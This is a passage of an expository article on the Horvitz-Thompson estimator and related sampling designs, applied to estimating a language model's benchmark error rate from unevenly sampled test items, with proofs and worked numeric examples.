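# Estimating a model's test score from unevenly sampled items: the Horvitz-Thompson estimator

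## A test score from an unevenly sampled set of items

The Horvitz-Thompson estimator is a formula that survey statisticians developed around 1950. It estimates the average or total of some quantity over a finite collection, using a sample in which some members were more likely to be selected than others. It divides each sampled value by the probability that its member would be selected. People who evaluate machine-learning models now face a similar problem when they want a model's score on a whole test set but can score only some of the items, and have sampled those items unevenly.

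Testing a model costs money because the model needs computing time to produce each answer, and a person or program then has to grade it. Running a single language model through HELM, a large benchmark suite graded by a program, can cost $9,337 in fees, a 2022 figure that Kawano, Li and Parker (2026) repeat in *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*. Grading by human experts costs more. Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues (2021) point out in *Active Testing* that one label can take expert researchers weeks of lab time. Developers pay for testing again with each candidate model and each release.

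### The target and the notation

The model is fixed: nobody trains it further while the evaluation runs. The *test pool* is a fixed, finite set of N items. Running the model on item i and grading the answer gives a *loss* ℓ_i, which is 1 if the model is wrong and 0 if it is right, although the arithmetic works just as well for a squared error or a rating out of 100. The quantity to estimate is the average loss over the whole pool, the *full-test-set score*:

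L = (1/N) Σ ℓ_i, summed over all N items.

With losses of 0 and 1 this is the error rate, so lower is better.

The evaluator can score only n items, usually far fewer than N, and chooses them by a random rule called a *sampling design*. Item i's *inclusion probability* π_i is its chance of being in the sample. If every item has the same probability n/N, the plain average of the sampled losses is *unbiased*, meaning that its average over repeated draws from the same pool equals the average loss of the whole pool. The randomness comes only from the draw, since the losses are fixed numbers, even though the evaluator never sees most of them.

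L describes only these N items. Often people want to know how frequently the model would err on the whole stream of questions that the pool came from. This *population score* is the expected loss over the distribution behind the pool. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) defines the population score but uses the pool average instead, because the distribution is unknown.

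If the pool is a random draw from the population, L is an unbiased estimate of the population score, and for losses of 0 and 1 its standard deviation is about √(L(1 − L)/N). For a model with a 14% error rate, the standard deviation is 1.1 percentage points on a pool of 1,000 items, 2.5 points on the 198 graduate-level science questions of GPQA-Diamond, and about 0.3 points on the 12,032 questions of MMLU-Pro. Better sampling within the pool cannot reduce this error, because it would remain even if the evaluator scored every item. If the pool was curated, as many benchmarks are, the formula does not apply, and the evaluator has to judge how far L is from the population score.

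Survey statisticians have long argued about this. J.N.K. Rao, in a historical review for Statistics Canada's *Survey Methodology* (2005), recalls that William Cochran objected in 1939 to treating a population as "a fixed batch of known numbers". The objection has some force for a country's farms or households, but a test pool really is a fixed batch. Kawano and colleagues also stress a practical advantage of estimating L. An interval for L needs no assumption about any wider population, so it keeps its meaning when the users of a system change.

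### Why the sample is uneven

Evaluators most often sample unevenly because items differ in difficulty. An evaluator who expects the model to get most items right will want to use more of the budget on items it is likely to get wrong. Kossen and colleagues call the careful choice of test items *active testing*. They choose items using a *surrogate*, a second model that predicts how the first will do. When the score is accuracy, their rule picks an item with probability proportional to the surrogate's estimate of the chance that the model's answer is wrong. In practice this favours items on which the two models disagree.

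Evaluators may also sample unevenly because some items are rare. *Evaluating machine learning models in non-standard settings* (Hornung, Nalenz and colleagues, 2023) describes how survey designers routinely oversample minority groups, or companies with exceptionally high revenues, so that enough of them appear in the data. An evaluator who wants to report on a seldom-used language might oversample items in that language for the same reason. Labelling cost is another reason to sample unevenly, since some items need a specialist to label them. *On the Determination of Optimum Probabilities in Sampling* (Hansen and Hurwitz, 1949) gives a method for finding the selection probabilities that minimise the variance of an estimate at a fixed cost.

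Sometimes sampling is uneven because the items are grouped. Hornung and colleagues give the example of a reading study that first samples schools and then pupils within each chosen school. A pupil's inclusion probability is the school's probability times the pupil's probability given the school, and this product can differ between pupils. Inclusion probabilities can differ in the same way when we sample documents first and then questions about each document.

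Some samples have no sampling design. In a deployed system, a conversation often reaches a human grader because a user complained, a filter flagged it or a reviewer happened to notice it. The inclusion probabilities are then unknown, and some may be zero, which makes the problem harder than the one covered here.

### A pool of 1,000 items

Suppose the pool has 1,000 items, 200 hard and 800 easy. The model gets 100 of the hard items and 40 of the easy ones wrong, so its true error rate is 140/1,000, or 14%.

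The evaluator can afford about 100 items and favours the hard ones, giving each hard item π = 0.25 and each easy item π = 0.0625. On average the sample then holds 50 hard items and 50 easy ones. Half of the hard ones are errors, which makes 25, and 5% of the easy ones are errors, which makes 2.5. The plain average is therefore about 27.5/100, or 27.5%, nearly twice the truth. (Dividing each result by its π before averaging over the pool brings the estimate back to 14% on average.)

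Hard items make up a fifth of the pool but half of the sample, and the plain average does not correct for this. The grading is correct and the model has not changed.

Uneven sampling can also make the model look better than it is. Suppose the evaluator instead favours easy items because they are cheap to label, with π = 0.12 for easy items and 0.02 for hard ones. The sample still holds about 100 items, but only 4 of them are hard, and the plain average is 6.8%.

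The plain average can also put two models in the wrong order. Suppose a second model errs on 60 hard items and 100 easy ones. Its true error rate is 16%, so it is the worse model. Under the original design, its plain average is about 21%, against 27.5% for the better model. This is worse than inflating all scores uniformly, which would leave the ranking intact. Kossen and colleagues warn that picking the items where a model is least certain tends to overestimate its loss, more so for overconfident models, which makes comparisons between models less reliable.

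### The size of the bias

Let R_i be 1 if item i is in the sample and 0 if it is not. The plain average is Σ R_i ℓ_i / Σ R_i, with both sums over the whole pool. Averaged over repeated draws, R_i equals π_i, so the top becomes Σ π_i ℓ_i and the bottom Σ π_i. The plain average therefore centres on

Σ π_i ℓ_i / Σ π_i.

Divide top and bottom by N, so that both become averages over the pool, and subtract L:

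bias = [mean(π_i ℓ_i) − mean(π_i) × mean(ℓ_i)] / mean(π_i).

The expression in square brackets is the definition of a covariance, so

bias = Cov(π_i, ℓ_i) / mean(π_i).

In the example, mean(π_i ℓ_i) is (100 × 0.25 + 40 × 0.0625)/1,000 = 0.0275. The mean of π_i is 0.1 and the mean loss is 0.14, so the covariance is 0.0275 − 0.014 = 0.0135. Dividing by the mean of π_i, 0.1, gives 0.135, the 13.5-point gap between 27.5% and 14%.

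The formula is exact when the design fixes the sample size. If the size varies from draw to draw, the formula is approximate, because the average of a ratio differs slightly from the ratio of the averages. With an independent coin flip for each item in the example, the difference is negligible, at about 0.02 percentage points.

The covariance form shows when the plain average stays unbiased under uneven sampling. If the probabilities vary a lot but are unrelated to the losses, the covariance is zero and so is the bias, although Hornung and colleagues note that the estimate gets noisier. The plain average becomes biased when the probabilities are correlated with the losses, and selecting items for difficulty creates that correlation on purpose.

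There is also an exact version for a single sample. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, keeps the indicators R_i in place of the probabilities and shows that the error of the plain average is always

ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ,

where ρ is the correlation across the pool between being in the sample and having a high loss, f = n/N is the fraction sampled, and σ is the standard deviation of the losses. This is pure algebra and holds for any sample, random or not. In a typical draw from the example, ρ is about 0.13, the middle term is 3 and σ is 0.347, which multiply to the same 13.5 points.

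### More items do not cure it

If the evaluator scores more items by multiplying every inclusion probability by the same factor, the covariance and the mean of π_i both grow by that factor, so their ratio does not change. The table shows the example at increasing budgets. Its last column is the margin of a textbook 95% interval around the plain average.

| Items scored | π, hard | π, easy | Plain average | Bias (points) | Textbook margin (points) |
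|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.25 | 0.0625 | 27.5% | 13.5 | ±8.8 |
| 200 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 27.5% | 13.5 | ±6.2 |
| 400 | 1 | 0.25 | 27.5% | 13.5 | ±4.4 |
| 600 | 1 | 0.5 | 20.0% | 6.0 | ±3.2 |

At 400 items the evaluator has scored every hard item in the pool, and the bias has not changed. Any further items must be easy ones, so the design becomes less uneven and the bias falls, reaching zero when the evaluator has scored all 1,000 items. Meanwhile the margin shrinks at every step, so the interval narrows around a wrong score. Meng calls this the "Big Data Paradox".

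With 100 unevenly sampled items, the mean squared error of the plain average in the example is already about as large as that of an average over six uniformly drawn items.

Much weaker selection also biases the average. Kawano and colleagues tested this on PRISM, a dataset of conversations with language models in which the users rated every response, so the true averages are known. They made responses that the user had rejected about twice as likely to be drawn as the others, then averaged the ratings as if the draw had been uniform. With 5% of the responses sampled, the correlation between selection and rating had a magnitude of only 0.029, less than a quarter of that in the example above. Across 63 domains and 100 repeated draws, the bias persisted as the sample grew, and the 95% intervals contained the true average well under 95% of the time.

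Meng's own example is more extreme. He estimated a correlation of about −0.005 for self-reported Trump voters in a large survey before the 2016 US election. With that correlation, an average over 2.3 million people (1% of eligible voters) is about as accurate as one over a simple random sample of 400. For a given correlation, the error grows relative to the usual benchmark of 1/√n as the population size N grows. Such a correlation is therefore probably a bigger concern for evaluators who sample from millions of logged conversations than for those with a benchmark of 1,000 questions.

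### Where the estimator comes from

Survey statisticians first used unequal probabilities to gain precision. In 1943 Morris Hansen and William Hurwitz, at the US Census Bureau, drew one cluster of units from each part of the population with probability proportional to the cluster's size, which Rao and Fuller (2017), in *Sample survey theory and methods*, credit with significant reductions in variance. Drawing several units without putting any back needed further theory, which R.D. Narain published in an Indian agricultural statistics journal in 1951 and Horvitz and Thompson published a year later in *A Generalization of Sampling Without Replacement from a Finite Universe*. Rao, in the Statistics Canada review, argues that the estimator should be named after all three, and some statisticians do this, as in *A note on the consistency of the Narain-Horvitz-Thompson estimator* (2014), but the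 shorter name is more common. Machine learning researchers took up the idea much later. When Kossen and colleagues proposed active testing in 2021, they observed that researchers had put much work into choosing which training items to label but had largely ignored the cost of labelling test items. Their own correction uses related weights from importance sampling, a simulation technique. Hornung and colleagues explicitly applied the Horvitz-Thompson formula to model evaluation in 2023, and Liu and colleagues used it in 2026 to score language models on a small budget. Outside benchmarks, Pinterest uses an estimator of this kind on a daily random sample of its traffic to measure how much content breaks its rules.

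## How inverse-probability weighting removes the bias

Horvitz and Thompson correct the bias of the plain average by dividing each sampled loss by the item's inclusion probability:

L̂ = (1/N) Σ ℓ_i / π_i, summed over the sampled items.

The factor 1/π_i is the item's *weight*. Survey statisticians usually think of a weight as the number of population units that the sampled unit represents, as Strief and Meeden explain in *Weights and Horvitz-Thompson*. In the running example, a hard item (π = 0.25) represents 4 hard items, counting itself, and an easy item (π = 0.0625) represents 16 easy ones. An average sample has 25 errors on hard items and 2.5 on easy items, which count as 25 × 4 = 100 and 2.5 × 16 = 40. The total is 140 errors in 1,000 items, which is the true error rate of 14%.

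If every item has the same probability n/N, every weight is N/n and the formula reduces to the plain average of the n sampled losses.

### The proof

Let R_i again be 1 if item i is in the sample and 0 if it is not. Unscored items then contribute zero, so the sum can run over the whole pool:

L̂ = (1/N) Σ R_i ℓ_i / π_i, summed over all N items.

Write E[·] for the average over repeated draws of the sample. Then

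1. E[L̂] = E[(1/N) Σ R_i ℓ_i / π_i]
2. = (1/N) Σ E[R_i] ℓ_i / π_i
3. = (1/N) Σ π_i ℓ_i / π_i
4. = (1/N) Σ ℓ_i = L.

Line 2 follows because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages, and N, ℓ_i and π_i are the same in every draw. Only R_i is random. It equals 1 with probability π_i and 0 otherwise, so its average is π_i, which gives line 3. The π_i in each term then cancel.

Cohen and Kaplan (2011) work through the cancellation for a single item in *Get the Most out of Your Sample*. A hard item that the model gets wrong contributes 4 to the weighted count in a quarter of the draws and 0 in the rest, so on average it contributes 1, which is its loss.

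### Conditions for the proof

The draws do not have to be independent, because the average of a sum equals the sum of the averages whether or not they are. Liu and colleagues rely on this when they divide the test pool into groups and score a fixed number m_h of the N_h items in each. Once one item is in the sample, the other items in its group are less likely to be, so the indicators are dependent. But each item's inclusion probability is still m_h/N_h, and Liu and colleagues prove that the estimate is unbiased for any grouping that puts at least one item per group in the sample. In the running example, the evaluator could score exactly 50 of the 200 hard items and exactly 50 of the 800 easy ones, and the weights would still be 4 and 16.

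The proof also does not depend on the sample size (it holds for a sample of one) or on any assumption about which items the model will fail. Suppose an evaluator uses a surrogate to set the probabilities, and it labels the wrong 200 items as hard. The evaluator then oversamples those items, but the weights cancel the oversampling. The estimate is noisier, but its expected value is still L.

Two conditions matter. One is positivity, which requires every item with a nonzero loss to have π_i above zero. An item that can never enter the sample drops out of the sum, and no other formula can recover its loss, because two pools that differ only in that loss produce exactly the same samples. Aronow and Samii note in *Variance estimation for the Horvitz-Thompson estimator* that unbiased estimation of a total is impossible in that case.

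The evaluator must also divide by each item's actual inclusion probability. Redrawing a sample because it looks unbalanced, or dropping items on which the grader timed out, changes these probabilities, so the original weights no longer match them.

### Sampling with replacement

Sometimes an evaluator draws one item at a time and puts it back, so the same item can come up twice. Let p_i be the probability of drawing item i on any one draw, so that the p_i add up to 1 over the pool. The Hansen-Hurwitz estimator, from the 1943 work on unequal probabilities, divides each loss by the number of draws times the per-draw probability:

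(1/N) Σ ℓ_i / (n p_i), summed over the n draws.

On any one draw, the expected value of ℓ_i / p_i is Σ p_i × ℓ_i / p_i = Σ ℓ_i, the total loss over the pool. The mean over n draws, counting an item each time it is drawn, has the same expected value, so dividing that mean by N gives an estimate whose expected value is L.

The Horvitz-Thompson estimator also works for this design. It counts each distinct item once, however often it came up, and uses the probability that the item came up at all:

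π_i = 1 − (1 − p_i)^n.

Suppose the evaluator in the running example makes 100 draws with replacement, with p = 0.0025 for each hard item and 0.000625 for each easy one. The Hansen-Hurwitz weights are again 4 and 16 per draw. The inclusion probabilities are 0.221 and 0.0606, so the Horvitz-Thompson weights are slightly larger, at 4.52 and 16.50 per distinct item. The increase makes up for the roughly 7 draws in 100 that repeat an item already in the sample.

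The two estimators differ a lot when repeats are common but give nearly the same result when repeats are rare, usually because the sample is small and the pool is large. Penn State's course notes *Unequal Probability Sampling* include an example small enough to list every outcome. Three farms grow 11, 6 and 25 units of wheat, 42 in total. A surveyor draws twice with replacement, with per-draw probabilities of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5, and estimates the total.

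| Farms drawn | Probability | Hansen-Hurwitz | Horvitz-Thompson |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 twice | 0.09 | 36.67 | 21.57 |
| 2 twice | 0.04 | 30.00 | 16.67 |
| 3 twice | 0.25 | 50.00 | 33.33 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.12 | 33.33 | 38.24 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.30 | 43.33 | 54.90 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.20 | 40.00 | 50.00 |

Both columns have a probability-weighted average of 42, but the Horvitz-Thompson estimates have a variance of 146.46, against 34.67 for Hansen-Hurwitz. The per-draw probabilities are roughly proportional to the yields, so a single draw gives a decent Hansen-Hurwitz estimate. The Horvitz-Thompson estimate drops sharply whenever the surveyor draws the same farm twice.

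### What unbiasedness does not promise

Unbiasedness concerns the average over all the samples the design could produce, but an evaluator gets only one sample. In the farm example, the possible Horvitz-Thompson estimates range from 16.67 to 54.90, and none of them equals 42.

The running example is less extreme, but a few items can still change the estimate a lot. Each error on an easy item adds 16/1,000, or 1.6 percentage points. If the evaluator samples each item independently, about one sample in 13 contains no easy errors. With the usual 25 hard errors, the estimate is then 10%. About one sample in 27 contains six or more easy errors, which raises the estimate to at least 19.6% with the same 25 hard errors. *Worth Weighting?* (2017), a paper on survey experiments, describes the estimator as "well known to be highly variable" for this reason.

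The estimate can exceed 100%, because the weights add up to N only on average. If a model gets every item wrong and the sample happens to contain 50 hard items and 55 easy ones, the weights add up to 50 × 4 + 55 × 16 = 1,080, so the estimated error rate is 108%. Capping the estimate at 100% introduces a bias, because it lowers the high estimates without raising the low ones. *Worth Weighting?* suggests dividing by the sum of the weights in the sample instead of by N. This gives the Hájek estimator, which is also slightly biased.

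For the same reason, the estimated error rate and the estimated accuracy need not add up to 100%. Suppose the 105 sampled items include 25 hard errors and 3 easy ones. The weighted errors give an error rate of 14.8%, and the weighted correct answers, 25 hard and 52 easy, give an accuracy of 93.2%. Subtracting that accuracy from 100% gives an error rate of 6.8% from the same answers, although both ways of estimating the error rate are unbiased.

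### Other metrics and several models

The proof does not require ℓ_i to be 0 or 1, so the same weights give an unbiased estimate of any average over items, such as the mean squared error, the mean rating from a grader, the mean cost per answer or the share of answers that break a rule. *Sampling Algorithms, from Survey Sampling to Monte Carlo Methods* (Ghojogh et al., 2020) treats totals, means and proportions as special cases of one formula. To estimate the error rate on a subgroup, the evaluator adds up the weighted losses of its sampled items and divides by the subgroup's size in the pool, if that size is known.

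Unbiasedness does not carry over to nonlinear functions of an average. The estimate of the mean squared error is unbiased, but its square root underestimates the root mean squared error on average. Ratios such as recall need separate treatment, as do metrics that compare items with one another. Hornung and colleagues give the area under the ROC curve as an example of such a metric, since it depends on how a classifier ranks items.

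The evaluator can also score several models on one sample. The inclusion probabilities describe how the evaluator chose the items, so they don't depend on which model answers. *Optimal Data Acquisition for Statistical Estimation* (Chen, Immorlica and colleagues, 2018) writes this as a Horvitz-Thompson estimate of several averages at once, and the estimate of each average is unbiased.

The plain averages wrongly put the second model in the running example ahead of the first. On average, the sample contains 15 of the second model's 60 errors on hard items and 6.25 of its 100 errors on easy ones. Weighting these gives 15 × 4 + 6.25 × 16 = 160 errors, or 16%. The weighted estimates therefore centre on 16% for the second model and 14% for the first, which puts them in the right order. The evaluator can reuse the same sample of 100 or so items for the second model and needs only its answers to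 them.

The estimates for different models are not independent, because they share a sample. *Random Is Almost Enough?* (2026) works this out for uniformly drawn subsets of a benchmark, with the models' scores fixed and only the subset random. The covariance between two models' estimation errors is proportional to the covariance of their scores across the items. If two models tend to fail the same questions, a sample with too many of those questions lowers both estimates. This helps with comparisons, because an item that both models get wrong contributes equally to both estimates and cancels in the difference. It also means that surprisingly bad scores from five models on one sample are not five separate pieces of evidence that the benchmark is hard.

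Reusing a sample has other drawbacks. An evaluator who chose the probabilities to suit one model may get a much noisier estimate for another, particularly if the other model fails on items that seemed easy. And if the evaluator scores twenty models and reports the lowest estimated error rate, that number is too low on average, even though each estimate is unbiased, because the lowest estimate is likely to belong to a model that the random sample happened to favor.

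### Comparison with other unbiased estimators

Suppose the evaluator estimates L by (1/N) Σ w_i ℓ_i over the sampled items, where the weight w_i does not depend on which other items are in the sample. The average of this estimate over repeated draws is (1/N) Σ π_i w_i ℓ_i, summed over the whole pool. The estimate is unbiased only if this average equals L for every possible pool, including one in which the model fails only on item i. In that pool L is 1/N and the average is π_i w_i / N, so w_i must be 1/π_i. The Horvitz-Thompson estimator is therefore the only unbiased estimator with fixed weights.

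Some papers, including one by Chen and colleagues, call the Horvitz-Thompson estimator the unique unbiased linear estimator without stating that the weights must not depend on the sample. *A systematic investigation of classical causal inference strategies under mis-specification* (2018) points out that there are many unbiased linear estimators if the weights may depend on the sample. One is the Hansen-Hurwitz estimator, in which an item's total weight depends on how often it was drawn.

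Godambe (1955), in *A Unified Theory of Sampling From Finite Populations*, showed that no unbiased linear estimator has the smallest variance for every pool. This is true even under simple random sampling, as *Pseudo Empirical Likelihood Inference for Non-Probability Survey Samples* (2025) notes. With the farm yields in the table, Hansen-Hurwitz has by far the smaller variance. If only the third farm grew wheat, still 25 units, Horvitz-Thompson would have the smaller variance, 208.3 compared with 312.5 for Hansen-Hurwitz.

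No single unbiased estimator has the smallest variance for every pool, at least if estimators may include a constant. Suppose the evaluator guesses the loss of every item in advance, then adds the average guess to a Horvitz-Thompson estimate of the average difference between the losses and the guesses. This estimator is unbiased whatever the guesses are, and if they are all right, it gives the exact score from any sample. Any pool's losses could be the guesses, so an estimator with the smallest variance for every pool would have to be exact for every pool. That is impossible unless the evaluator scores every item.

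Horvitz-Thompson does have a weaker kind of optimality, called *admissibility*. When the values can be anything, no other unbiased estimator is at least as precise for every pool and more precise for some. Aronow and Lopatto (2026) cite this 1965 result by Godambe and Joshi in *Minimax unbiased estimation for finite populations with bounded outcomes*.

Aronow and Lopatto study values with known bounds, such as a loss between 0 and 1, and guess the midpoint, here 0.5, for every item. If the evaluator includes items independently of one another, this guess gives the smallest worst-case error of any unbiased estimator. For losses of 0 and 1, the resulting estimate is the average of the two error rates above, the one from weighted errors and the one from subtracting the weighted accuracy from 100%.

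With the running example's probabilities and independent coin flips, the standard deviation of the midpoint version is 5.6 percentage points regardless of which items the model gets wrong. For plain Horvitz-Thompson, it is zero for a perfect model, 3.0 points for the model with a 14% error rate, and 11.2 points for a model that fails every item. Weighting the errors is the better choice for a model that is usually right, because the worst case is unrealistic for it. For a model that is usually wrong, the evaluator should weight the correct answers and subtract the result from 100%.

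## Sampling designs and the variance of the estimate

The Horvitz-Thompson estimate equals L on average, but its typical distance from L in a single sample depends on the sampling design. The usual measure of this distance is the variance, the average squared difference between the estimate and L over repeated samples. Its square root, the *standard error*, is in the same units as the score. Two designs that give every item the same inclusion probability can still have different variances, because they can differ in which items they tend to sample together.

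### The general formula

Write the estimate once more as a sum over the whole pool, L̂ = (1/N) Σ R_i ℓ_i / π_i. Only the indicators R_i are random. The variance of such a sum runs over all pairs of items, including each item paired with itself:

Var(L̂) = (1/N²) Σ_i Σ_j (ℓ_i/π_i)(ℓ_j/π_j) Cov(R_i, R_j).

The product R_i R_j equals 1 when both items are in the sample and 0 otherwise, so its average is the joint inclusion probability π_ij, and the covariance is π_ij − π_i π_j. For an item paired with itself, R_i R_i is just R_i, and the covariance is π_i − π_i², or π_i(1 − π_i). Separating the two cases gives

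Var(L̂) = (1/N²) [ Σ_i ℓ_i² (1 − π_i)/π_i + Σ_{i≠j} ℓ_i ℓ_j (π_ij − π_i π_j)/(π_i π_j) ].

The sampling design affects the first sum only through the inclusion probabilities, and its other features affect only the second sum. If the model fails two items that appear together less often than they would under independent draws, their term in the second sum is negative and lowers the variance. If they appear together more often than that, the term is positive.

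Positive terms can greatly increase the variance. Suppose the 1,000 items are questions on 100 documents, ten to a document, and the evaluator draws 10 documents at random and scores every question on them. Each question has π = 0.1. Two questions on the same document have π_ij = 0.1, ten times the 0.01 they would have if drawn independently. If the model's 140 errors came from getting every question wrong on 14 documents, the standard error would be 10.5 percentage points, compared with 3.3 for 100 questions drawn individually.

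Many designs have π_ij ≤ π_i π_j for every pair of items. Because losses are never negative, no term in the second sum is then positive, and the variance cannot exceed that of sampling each item independently with the same π_i. *A note on the consistency of the Narain-Horvitz-Thompson estimator* lists stratified, conditional Poisson and pivotal sampling among the designs with this property. Chauvet and Gerber (2020), in *Exponential inequalities for sampling designs*, collect proofs that simple random, conditional Poisson and pivotal sampling have a stronger property, negative association. Roughly, this means that when more items than expected are sampled from one part of the pool, fewer than expected tend to be sampled from the rest.

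### When the sample size is fixed

If the design always selects exactly n items, the sum of all the R_j is a constant, and nothing covaries with a constant. So Σ_j Cov(R_i, R_j) = 0 for every item i. The variance then has a second form, which survey statisticians call Sen-Yates-Grundy after two papers of 1953:

Var(L̂) = (1/(2N²)) Σ_{i≠j} (π_i π_j − π_ij) (ℓ_i/π_i − ℓ_j/π_j)².

It follows from expanding the square. The terms in (ℓ_i/π_i)² and (ℓ_j/π_j)² drop out because each multiplies a sum of covariances that equals zero, and the remaining cross term is the general formula.

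In this form only differences between weighted losses matter. If ℓ_i/π_i were the same for every item, any fixed-size sample would give exactly L.

Simple random sampling, in which every set of n items is equally likely, makes a good test of the formula. With n = 100 and N = 1,000, π_i is 0.1 and π_ij is n(n − 1)/(N(N − 1)) = 0.00991, a little below π_iπ_j = 0.01. A pair of items adds to the variance only if the model gets one right and the other wrong. There are 140 × 860 = 120,400 such pairs, and each adds 10² × 0.00009009 = 0.009009, for a total of 1,084.7. Dividing by N² gives a variance of 0.0010847, and the square root is a standard error of 3.3 points. Ghojogh and colleagues give the familiar shortcut that produces the same variance, (1 − n/N) S²/n, where S² is the variance of the losses with N − 1 in the denominator.

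### Poisson sampling

Poisson sampling is the easiest design to carry out. For each item, the evaluator generates a random number between 0 and 1 and scores the item if the number is below π_i. The flips are independent, so all covariances between different items are zero and only the first sum remains:

Var(L̂) = (1/N²) Σ ℓ_i² (1 − π_i)/π_i.

In the running example, each error on a hard item adds 0.75/0.25 = 3 to the sum and each error on an easy item adds 0.9375/0.0625 = 15. The total is 100 × 3 + 40 × 15 = 900, and the standard error is √900/1,000, or 3.0 points. The 40 errors on easy items account for two thirds of the variance, although there are 100 errors on hard items.

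Items that the model gets right add nothing to the variance, however small their π_i. Items with a large loss and a small π_i inflate it, because (1 − π_i)/π_i is close to 1/π_i when π_i is small. Suppose that one of the 40 easy errors had π = 0.001 instead of 0.0625. It would add 999 to the sum instead of 15, and this one item in a thousand would raise the standard error from 3.0 to 4.3 points. *Improved Horvitz-Thompson Estimator in Survey Sampling* (2018) treats this sensitivity to very small probabilities as the estimator's main drawback. When losses are on a wider scale, the size of the loss matters even more, because the variance formula squares it.

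The design from the first section that favoured cheap, easy items (π = 0.12 for easy and 0.02 for hard) has a worse version of the same problem. Each error on a hard item adds 49 to the variance of the estimated total, and the standard error is 7.2 points, more than twice that of the design that favours hard items. A later section explains how to find the best π_i.

The sample size is also random under Poisson sampling. It has mean Σ π_i and variance Σ π_i(1 − π_i), which is 84.4 in the example, so about one sample in 20 has fewer than 82 items or more than 118. This is awkward with a fixed grading budget. The random size also makes the estimate less precise, and *Sharp exponential inequalities in survey sampling* (2016) calls it the design's major drawback for that reason. With π = 0.1 for every item, the standard error is 3.55 points under Poisson sampling and 3.3 under simple random sampling,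 and the random sample size accounts for all of the difference.

Still, Poisson sampling needs no preparation, and the evaluator can decide whether to include each item without knowing which others were included. This suits a very large pool or a stream of logged conversations.

### Conditional Poisson sampling

Conditional Poisson sampling, which the Czech statistician Jaroslav Hájek studied in 1964, keeps the unequal probabilities but fixes the size. *Learning from Survey Training Samples* (2016) describes it as two steps:

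1. Draw a Poisson sample, using suitably adjusted coin probabilities p_i.
2. If the sample does not have exactly n items, discard all of it and return to step 1. Otherwise stop.

In the running example about one Poisson draw in 23 has exactly 100 items.

The adjustment is necessary because discarding samples, like any redrawing, changes the inclusion probabilities. For example, suppose three items have coin probabilities 0.8, 0.7 and 0.5, and the design keeps only samples of two. The coins select the first and second items with probability 0.28, the first and third with 0.12, and the second and third with 0.07, for a total of 0.47. Among the samples it keeps, the first item appears with probability 0.40/0.47 = 0.85, the second with 0.74 and the third with 0.40.

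No formula converts the desired π_i into the right p_i, as *Agnostic Model-Assisted Estimation with Machine Learning for Survey Data* (2026) notes, so a computer has to search for them. The standard method, which Xiang-Hui Chen, Arthur Dempster and Jun Liu published in 1994, starts with p_i = π_i and computes the inclusion probabilities that would result. It then adds the desired probability minus the resulting one to each p_i, and repeats until the two match. In large samples the correction is tiny. Without it, the hard items in the running example would have π = 0.2502 instead of 0.25, and the easy ones 0.0624 instead of 0.0625.

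Discarding samples is unnecessary in practice. Skalnes and Oberst (2026), in *Fixed-Size Active Statistical Inference*, describe a program that goes through the pool once, selecting each item with a probability that depends only on the item and on how many items the program has already selected. It looks up these probabilities in a table. For samples of 1,000 from pools of about 6,000 to 190,000 items, preparing the table took between 0.4 and 17 seconds, and each draw then took a few milliseconds. But the table has roughly n × N entries, so a sample of 10,000 from a pool of ten million would need about 800 gigabytes.

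With equal inclusion probabilities, rejective sampling is the same as simple random sampling (*Approximation of rejective sampling inclusion probabilities and application to high order correlations*, 2012). With unequal ones, it has the highest entropy of any fixed-size design with the given π_i. Tillé and Wilhelm (2016), in *Probability Sampling Designs*, recommend high-entropy designs because their estimates approach a normal distribution faster.

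The exact variance requires every π_ij, but Hájek's large-sample approximation does not:

Var(L̂) ≈ (1/N²) Σ (ℓ_i − π_i β)² (1 − π_i)/π_i, where β = Σ ℓ_i(1 − π_i) / Σ π_i(1 − π_i).

This is the Poisson formula with π_i β subtracted from each loss, which removes the variance caused by the varying sample size. In the example, β = 112.5/84.375 = 1.33. The sum falls from 900 to 750 and the standard error from 3.0 to about 2.7 points.

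### Stratified sampling

Stratified sampling is the grouped design from the previous section, with a simple random sample of n_h items from the N_h in each group h. Draws in different groups are independent, so the variance is a sum over groups:

Var(L̂) = Σ_h (N_h/N)² (1 − n_h/N_h) S_h²/n_h,

where S_h² is the variance of the losses inside group h. Differences between the groups have dropped out entirely.

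With 50 items from each group, the hard items contribute 0.04 × 0.75 × 0.2513/50 = 0.000151 to the variance and the easy ones 0.64 × 0.9375 × 0.0476/50 = 0.000571. The total is 0.000721, which gives a standard error of 2.69 points, slightly smaller than the 2.74 points under conditional Poisson sampling. The number of hard items in a conditional Poisson sample varies, with a standard deviation of about 4.6, and this adds about 0.00003 to the variance.

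Ghojogh and colleagues prove that stratified sampling improves on simple random sampling when each group's share of the sample equals its share of the pool and the groups are large. They state that it always does, but stratifying can increase the standard error under other allocations. Scoring 4 hard items and 96 easy ones would give a standard error of 5.2 points. The proportional split, 20 hard and 80 easy, gives 2.8, so most of the gain over simple random sampling in this example comes from the grouping and only a little from favouring hard items.

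### Systematic and pivotal sampling

In systematic sampling with equal probabilities, the evaluator takes every r-th item from an ordered list, starting at a random position among the first r. With unequal probabilities, the evaluator lays segments of length π_i end to end in list order to form a line of length n, picks a random starting point u between 0 and 1, and scores the items whose segments contain u, u + 1, u + 2 and so on.

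If the list has the hard items first, the sample in the running example always consists of every fourth hard item and every sixteenth easy one, 50 of each. Because u determines the whole sample, the design can produce only 16 different samples. Suppose someone had written the easy items from 16 templates in rotation, and all 40 easy errors were on one template. Then one draw in 16 would contain all 40 errors and the others none, and the easy items alone would give the estimate a standard error of 15.5 points. The evaluator would have no sure way to notice. *Sampling Designs on Finite Populations with Spreading Control Parameters* (2017) shows that most pairs of items can never appear together under systematic sampling, which makes an unbiased estimate of the variance impossible.

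Pivotal sampling, which Jean-Claude Deville and Yves Tillé introduced in 1998, also works down a list but makes a fresh random choice at every step. Chauvet (2012), in *On a characterization of ordered pivotal sampling*, sets out the procedure. It begins with the first two items, a and b:

1. If π_a + π_b is below 1, one of the two takes over the whole sum and the other drops out for good. Item a takes over with probability π_a/(π_a + π_b).
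2. If π_a + π_b is 1 or more, one of the two enters the sample and the other keeps the excess over 1. Item a enters with probability (1 − π_b)/(2 − π_a − π_b).
3. The item that is still undecided meets the next one on the list, and the process continues to the end.

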